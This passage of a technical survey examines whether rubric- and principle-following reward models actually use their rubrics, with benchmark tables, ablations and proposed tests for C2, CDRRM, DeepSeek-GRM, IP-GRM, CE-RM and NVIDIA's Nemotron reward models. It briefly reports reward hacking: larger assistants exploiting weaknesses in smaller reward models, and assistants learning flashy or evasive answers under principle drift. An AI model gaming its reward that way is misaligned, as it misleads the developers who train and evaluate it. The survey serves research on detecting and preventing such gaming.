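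Size may matter more. The scalar models all have 70 billion parameters, while the generative ones have between 8 and 49 billion, so the generative models may have learned fewer of the facts needed to spot an error. Reasoning may also make the scores too coarse. Once a model has written that a response meets the principle, it gives "Yes" a probability close to 1. If it reaches that conclusion about both responses, tiny differences in probability decide which one wins. A scalar model doesn't write a verdict before scoring, so its scores may better distinguish a small fault from none.

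### Position bias

Several of the generative models are also at a disadvantage because they are given both responses in one prompt and may favour one for its position. PrincipleBench and JudgeBench count such a model as right only if it picks the better response in both orders. On JudgeBench, Wang and colleagues found that RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second, but only 62.6% in both orders.

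The other shares can be calculated from these three numbers. In 14.5% of pairs the model was right only when the better response came first, and in 2.5% only when it came second. In another 20.4% it was wrong in both orders. The order therefore decided the verdict in 17% of pairs, and in most of those the model chose the first response.

The average over the two orders is 71.1%, so the strict rule lowers RewardAnything's score by 8.5 points. A model that scores responses separately loses no points this way, since order can't affect it. If the drop on PrincipleBench is similar, RewardAnything would average about 82% there, still well below the Bradley-Terry model. Position bias doesn't explain the 83.8% of NVIDIA's own generative model, which judges one response at a time.

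This bias can also distort a test for collapse. A judge that always picks the first response will keep its preference when the principle changes, so it will appear to ignore the principle. Swap tests on pairwise judges should therefore average the results over both response orders, as SALMON's labelling did.

### An assistant that doesn't see the principle

Wang and colleagues also used the generative reward model to train an assistant, again starting from Qwen3-32B. The assistant wrote four responses to each prompt without seeing any principle. The reward model scored them by a principle taken from raters' comments on older responses to the same prompt. The assistant's score rose from 44.0 to 55.6 on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult prompts on which Gemini 2.5 Pro compares answers with those of OpenAI's o3-mini.

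An assistant that can't see the principle can only learn to do well on average across the principles it might face, much as the Constitutional AI model learnt a blend of its 16 principles. A reward model that ignored every principle and scored general quality could have produced a similar improvement. The paper includes no comparison assistant trained with an ordinary reward model, so we don't know how much the principles contributed.

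### Later NVIDIA models

NVIDIA has kept using principle-following reward models in its Nemotron series of open models. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it trained a much larger generative reward model, starting from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It used principles to steer the assistant's behaviour on topics such as safety and the assistant's own identity.

The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* describes a new reward model built from Ultra itself. The developers chose this because they had noticed that larger assistants were more likely to exploit weaknesses in smaller reward models. The reward model compares two responses by whatever principles it receives, or by general helpfulness if it receives none. This default brings back general quality, which the 2025 dataset excluded. After each round of training, the developers look for weaknesses in the assistant and can change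 the principles to address them without retraining the reward model. That works only if the reward model follows the new principles, but the report's account of the reward model includes no removal or swap test.

When there are several principles, the Ultra reward model scores both responses on each one and then gives an overall judgment. Only the overall scores count as the reward. The overall judgment could therefore fall back on general quality, as one judge's did in RubricBench.

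In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the assistant's reward is instead the average of the scores for the individual rubric items, so the reward model no longer determines how they are combined. An answer's general quality can still influence each score. For example, the model might rate a well-written answer as more concise than it is.

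## Rubrics removed or made misleading during training

In the data for SALMON and RPR, changing the principle could change which response won. Many rubric-based reward models instead train on ordinary comparisons, each labelled with the response that people preferred overall. A language model adds a rubric to help the reward model find that response, but the label stays the same whatever the rubric contains.

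A model loses little by ignoring such an aid. Suppose people prefer answer A in the vaccine example. One rubric might ask about accuracy and clarity, and another about order and completeness, but the label is A with either. The agreement rate is 1, and a reward model that can already tell that A is better needs neither rubric. If the rubric's author saw only the prompt and the two responses, the rubric can't add any information about the label that they don't already contain. In the notation of the first section,

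I(L; P | X, Y₁, Y₂) = 0

A real model may still benefit from a rubric, because the rubric can include analysis the model would otherwise have to do itself, such as working out that a proof has to cover a special case. But this benefit should shrink as the model gets better at judging without a rubric.

Some developers also keep only the rubrics whose verdict matches the label, as in the OpenRubrics data that trained LatentGRM. Such a rubric carries information about the label, but it never conflicts with the overall preference, so training never penalises a model for ignoring the rubric and following the overall preference instead.

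### CDRRM: masking part of the rubric

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, used this filter to train a reward model with deliberately short rubrics. To show that short rubrics are enough, they first examined longer rubrics from an earlier method, which had at least seven items for most examples. They masked one to three items at random in the training data, along with their written rationales, then retrained the reward model and measured its accuracy on a validation set.

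| Column in the paper | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.65% | |
| Del 0 | 95.70% | +0.05 |
| Del 1 | 95.23% | −0.42 |
| Del 2 | 95.37% | −0.28 |

The column headings run from 0 to 2, although the text describes masking one to three items. "Del 0" could be a second run with nothing masked, or it could mean one masked item if the headings count from zero. Either way, accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points, and the loss did not grow steadily with the number of masked items. On a validation set of 2,000 pairs, the standard error of such a score would be about 0.46 points, so all three changes could be due to chance.

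Liu and colleagues conclude that many of the items are redundant, meaning that the remaining items tell the model the same things. But the result would look the same if the model had hardly used the rubric and had judged the responses directly. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it always left most of the rubric in place. Other tests could:

| Test on the trained model | If the items overlap but the model uses them | If the model hardly uses them |
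|---|---|---|
| Mask one to three items | Little change | Little change |
| Reverse one item | Little change, because the other items outweigh it | Little change |
| Replace the rubric with one for an unrelated prompt | Less accurate verdicts | Little change |
| Reverse every item | Most verdicts flip | Most verdicts stay the same |

Reversing every rubric item is the clearest of these tests. Retraining without a rubric would be less informative, because the new model could learn to judge from the responses alone even if the original had relied on the rubric.

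The medical judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested usually kept its verdict when they reversed a rubric item. Redundancy can't explain that result, because the judge applied one item at a time and had no other items to outweigh the reversed one. However, the judge had no training on rubrics, so its failure is not direct evidence about the model that Liu and colleagues retrained.

The finished CDRRM system gives some evidence that the content of rubrics matters. An unmodified Qwen3-8B judge scored 81.1% on the Hard comparisons of RM-Bench when given rubrics from the system's separate generator. Yu and colleagues had measured 74.4% for Qwen3-8B with a principle that put accuracy first, though they used a different prompt. Fine-tuning the judge on 3,000 rubric-based judgements left its Hard score almost unchanged at 81.0%.

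But the generator reads both responses before it writes the rubric. If it has already identified the better one, it can write a rubric that requires a detail found only in that response. The judge would then reproduce the generator's choice by applying the rubric.

### Poor rubrics or an inattentive model?

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, asked whether a reward model ignores its rubrics or the rubrics are just poor. They trained two language models, Tulu3-8B-SFT and Qwen3-8B, to reason about two responses and choose the better one, using 5,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback without rubrics. They then tested these "reasoning reward models" on the Hard comparisons of RM-Bench, with rubrics that the original language models had written.

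Each rubric has a short analysis of the prompt followed by a checklist of questions. For most examples, adding one randomly sampled rubric hardly changed the probability the model assigned to the correct response, which looks like collapse when taken alone.

Kawabata and Sugawara then sampled five rubrics per example and had GPT-5 rate each from 1 to 5 on how well it captured the prompt's intent and distinguished the better response from the worse one. They selected 300 examples with at least one good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and one bad rubric (1 or 2). The table shows percentage accuracy on those examples.

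| Reasoning reward model | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | 50.3 | 48.3 | 58.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 49.3 |

Replacing bad rubrics with good ones raised accuracy by 19 points for Tulu and 25 for Qwen. The responses were the same, so switching rubrics must have changed at least that share of the verdicts. The models were therefore using their rubrics. Random rubrics had little effect on average partly because the effects of good and bad ones offset each other.

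Removal tests can mislead, because deleting a mixture of helpful and harmful rubrics can leave accuracy unchanged even if the model follows every one of them.

The experiment doesn't show that the models can apply an arbitrary principle. The checklists draw on helpfulness, completeness, safety and instruction-following, which are all parts of general quality, so a bad rubric is usually a poor description of a good answer rather than of a different preference. The analysis also describes what an ideal answer should contain, and a mistake there could mislead a model that ignored the checklist.

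### How C2 makes misleading rubrics

Kawabata and Sugawara used the difference between good and bad rubrics to train a new system, C2. To produce the training data, they started with the same 5,000 comparisons and let the original language model both write and test the rubrics:

1. The model judges the two responses without a rubric. Its margin m₀ is the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.
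2. It writes 16 rubrics and judges the responses again with each, which gives a margin m(r) for each rubric r.
3. A rubric counts as helpful if m(r) > max(0, m₀) and as misleading if m(r) < min(0, m₀).
4. The helpful rubric with the highest margin and the misleading one with the lowest go into the training data. If either kind is missing, the model writes more rubrics, in up to five further rounds.

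Suppose the margin without a rubric is 0.8, which gives the preferred response a 69% chance. If four rubrics give margins of 1.9, 0.5, −0.3 and −1.4, the first is helpful. The second is neither helpful nor misleading, because the verdict is still right but less confident. The last two are misleading, and the one with −1.4, which lowers the preferred response's chance to 20%, goes into the training data.

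The procedure found both kinds of rubric for 4,903 of the comparisons with Tulu and 4,648 with Qwen. The model could therefore write a rubric that led it to the wrong answer for more than nine in ten comparisons. But these rubrics are the most extreme of 16 to 96 attempts, and small changes in wording can move a margin, so some may count as misleading because of their phrasing rather than their criteria. Comparing each rubric with a reworded version, as Yuan and colleagues did for LatentGRM, would show how often this happens.

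### What C2 learns to do with a rubric

C2's reward model trains on all 5,000 comparisons without a rubric, and on most of them twice more, once with the helpful rubric and once with the misleading one. This makes 14,806 training examples for Tulu and 14,296 for Qwen. The correct response is the same in all three versions of a comparison.

When the input includes a rubric, the model has to state whether the rubric is helpful or misleading before it chooses a response. Its reward is

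R = 0.6 × preference + 0.3 × rubric assessment + 0.1 × format

where each part is +1 if correct and −1 if not. A model that always chose the right response but guessed about the rubrics would average 0.7, and assessing them correctly would raise this to 1. Without the assessment term, a model that judged well by itself would have no reason to read the rubric.

A second model, the rubric generator, learns to write rubrics like the helpful ones by training on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred text more likely and a rejected text less likely. At test time, the generator writes one rubric for each comparison. If the reward model classifies the rubric as helpful, it keeps its verdict. Otherwise, it judges the responses again without a rubric.

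The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Own rubric" means the reasoning reward model received rubrics from its original language model, and "32B rubric" means they came from the larger Qwen3-32B. As before, a JudgeBench item counts as correct only if the verdict is right in both response orders.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, reasoning reward model | 73.7 | 64.9 | 45.6 | 35.8 | 55.0 |
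| Tulu, own rubric | 70.8 | 64.2 | 40.8 | 35.2 | 52.8 |
| Tulu, C2 | 77.2 | 65.6 | 50.7 | 39.8 | 58.3 |
| Tulu, 32B rubric | 84.9 | 77.7 | 59.6 | 59.2 | 70.4 |
| Qwen, reasoning reward model | 89.8 | 81.3 | 67.6 | 60.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen, own rubric | 90.8 | 81.3 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen, C2 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 78.5 |
| Qwen, 32B rubric | 91.3 | 84.6 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 78.4 |

C2 improved the average by 3.3 points for Tulu and 3.8 for Qwen. It generates about 2.3 to 2.4 times as much text as the reasoning reward model, but the extra text doesn't explain the whole gain. When Kawabata and Sugawara gave the reasoning reward model the same amount of computation and took a majority vote over its answers, C2 still led by roughly two to three points on RewardBench.

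The 32B rubrics helped Tulu far more than C2 did, especially on JudgeBench, where accuracy rose from 35.8% to 59.2%. Qwen3-32B had both responses as input when it wrote the rubrics, so the rubrics probably passed on much of its knowledge about which answer was right.

### When caution looks like collapse

Kawabata and Sugawara also varied the mix of good and bad rubrics across the 300 examples that had one of each. As the share of good rubrics fell from 90% to 10%, the accuracy of the reasoning reward models dropped from 53% to 39% for Tulu and from 73% to 52% for Qwen. C2's accuracy dropped only from 51% to 46% for Tulu and from 76% to 70% for Qwen.

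A model that ignored every rubric would also have a stable score, so stability alone doesn't show that a model judges rubrics well. For Tulu, C2 scored 51% with mostly good rubrics, barely above the reasoning reward model's 50.3% without any, so it seems to have gained little from the good ones. Kawabata and Sugawara acknowledge that weaker models may reject useful rubrics.

The Qwen version did much better, but perhaps not only because of its rubrics. Even when 90% of the rubrics were bad, it scored 70%, compared with 61.0% for the reasoning reward model without a rubric. C2 is supposed to discard bad rubrics and judge without them, so its training probably also improved its judgement without rubrics.

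Kawabata and Sugawara then removed parts of the system and tested each resulting version on three of the four benchmarks, leaving out JudgeBench. The last row is the average of the reasoning reward model's scores on those three benchmarks.

| System | Tulu | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Full C2 | 64.5 | 83.5 |
| Rubric generator not trained | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| Reward model not trained to assess rubrics | 62.7 | 81.2 |
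| No misleading rubrics in training | 60.9 | 80.7 |
| Reasoning reward model, no rubric | 61.4 | 79.6 |

When trained without misleading rubrics, the system scored half a point lower than the reasoning reward model for Tulu and about one point higher for Qwen. A model trained only on helpful rubrics is never trained to discount a poor one, but many rubrics are poor at test time.

However, removing the misleading rubrics also changed other parts of training. The generator couldn't be trained with DPO, which needs a rejected text for each preferred one, so it learned only by imitating helpful rubrics. The reward model trained on about a third fewer examples, and its training no longer gave it an incentive to label rubrics misleading. A cleaner test would keep the trained generator fixed and vary only the reward model's data.

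The generator did learn to write better rubrics. In a blind check of 80 rubrics from the original Qwen model and 80 from the C2 generator, the share without errors rose from 35.0% to 52.5%. The share with vague criteria, such as just asking whether the answer is accurate, improved the most, falling from 33.8% to 5.0%. But the share that demanded more than the prompt did rose from 12.5% to 18.8%.

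### Vetting a principle and obeying it

C2's misleading rubrics and SALMON's negated principles are both negative examples, but they teach opposite behaviour. The table shows both for the vaccine example, where answer A is generally better. In each row, the model receives a text that favours B.

| Training data | Correct label | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs (RPR) | B | Follow the principle |
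| Negated principles (SALMON) | B | Follow the principle, even if it asks for a worse answer |
| Misleading rubrics (C2) | A | Reject the rubric and judge without it |

A model trained on negated principles learns to follow them, whereas C2's model learns to check whether a rubric leads to the response that people prefer overall. It can do this by deciding for itself which response is better and calling the rubric misleading if it favors the other one. The model has to read the rubric, but its final decision rests on general quality.

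Whether a reward model should follow a rubric or vet it first depends on who wrote it. If a developer asks for brief answers, the model should prefer a brief answer even if most people would like a longer one. C2's model might classify that request as misleading and ignore it. If another language model wrote the rubric, vetting it is sensible because nobody asked for what it contains.

The reversal test can't show whether a model that keeps its verdict rejected the new rubric or never used it. C2's written assessments help distinguish the two cases, because a model that ignores rubrics should do no better than chance at telling helpful ones from misleading ones.

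If one model is trained on both kinds of data, the labels could contradict each other, because B would be correct when a developer asks for few words and A would be correct when an automatic rubric asks for the same thing. The model could learn both rules only if its input showed which texts are instructions and which are suggestions, for example by putting them in separate fields.

### Principles that the judge writes itself

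Some reward models write their own principles and then apply them. Before training DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model from the AI company DeepSeek, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested whether this helps (*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, 2025). For each comparison, they asked GPT-4o four times to write principles and score the responses by them. They kept the principles that led to scores matching the correct label, then compared these filtered principles with self-written ones and with no principles.

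The tests were the harder chat comparisons in RewardBench and a set based on IFEval, whose prompts contain instructions that a program can check. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Judge and principles | Hard chat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o, self-written | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, none | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B, self-written | 64.0 | 55.8 |
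| Gemma-2-27B, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Self-written principles slightly lowered accuracy in three of the four tests and raised it by 4.9 points in the fourth, Gemma on hard chat. Filtered principles helped in every test, which suggests that the quality of the principles was limiting the judges' accuracy. But the filter uses the correct label, which isn't available when a reward model scores new responses. For Gemma, the filtered principles also came from a stronger model, so their advantage can't be attributed to the filter alone.

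DeepSeek-GRM learns to write better principles through reinforcement learning. It reads the prompt and the responses, writes principles, critiques the responses and scores them. It gets a reward of +1 if the best response has the highest score and −1 otherwise. After this training, it averaged 69.9% on four benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that didn't write principles.

The 2.4-point difference shows that writing principles had become useful, but not that the model used them to judge, because writing them also gives the model more room to reason before it scores. One could test whether the principles' content matters by replacing them with principles written for another prompt and letting the model continue from there.

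In an earlier stage of training, a written critique could fail to guide the verdict. Some comparisons were too hard for the model that produced the training examples, so the DeepSeek researchers told it which response was best before asking it to write principles and a critique. They noticed that it sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. Leaving out these examples lowered the score by 0.8 points, while leaving out those written without the hint lowered it by 1.4.

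### Principles bent to fit the answer

A judge that reads an answer before writing its grading principles may choose principles that suit the answer. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, calls this principle drift. An assistant trained with such a judge can learn to write flashy or evasive answers that score well without being better.

Drift is most harmful when the judge scores each response separately. Suppose it reads the long vaccine answer and decides that a good answer is thorough, then reads the short one and decides that a good answer is brief. Both can get a high score, although no single standard would rate them equally. The additive shortcut from the NVIDIA section shows the problem more generally. If a score is the sum of the response's quality q and the easiness e of the principle, the margin between two responses with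 different principles p₁ and p₂ is

q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂) + e(p₁) − e(p₂)

The last two terms cancel only when the principle is shared, so here an assistant can raise its score by writing answers that lead the judge to an easy principle.

To fix this, the paper's reward model, IP-GRM, writes its principles from the question alone, before the judge reads any answer, so no answer can influence the standard the judge applies to it. IP-GRM generates one set of principles for each prompt and reuses it for all the responses the assistant produces to that prompt during a training step.

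In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters whether criteria are written before or after reading the response. They had the language model Qwen3-Max score responses one at a time under three conditions: with no request for criteria, with criteria written after reading each response, and with one set of criteria written from the prompt alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

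| Benchmark | Responses per prompt | No criteria | Written after each response | Written from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

Writing the criteria first added 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points compared with writing them after each response. The gain was larger on benchmarks with more responses per prompt. This would fit if scores are hard to compare when each response has its own criteria, but the benchmarks also differ in content and difficulty. Static benchmarks may understate the problem, because their responses come from models that were not trained to exploit this judge.

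DeepSeek-GRM is less prone to this form of drift because it can score several responses together under one set of principles. C2 and CDRRM also use one rubric for both responses. But all three are given the responses before they generate principles, so the principles can still favour a response the model already ranks higher.

Writing principles first doesn't guarantee good ones. The judges in RubricBench also wrote their rubrics from the instruction alone, but Zhang and colleagues found human rubrics far more useful. Hu and colleagues therefore trained their 4-billion-parameter model, CE-RM, to write better criteria. For each prompt, it writes several sets and scores the preferred and rejected responses under each. A set's reward increases with how often the preferred response scores higher. With four sets per prompt, the trained model averaged 77.4% over five benchmarks, up from 72.7% with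 one set, though it also produced more evaluations per prompt.

Writing the criteria first doesn't make the judge follow them either. A judge could write good criteria from the question, then score every answer by general quality. CE-RM's scoring instructions even allow an adjustment for qualities that the criteria don't cover. This protects good answers from an incomplete list, but it also lets general quality override the criteria. Giving the judge criteria written for a different purpose, such as a brief summary instead of a full explanation, would show how much its scores depend on the criteria.
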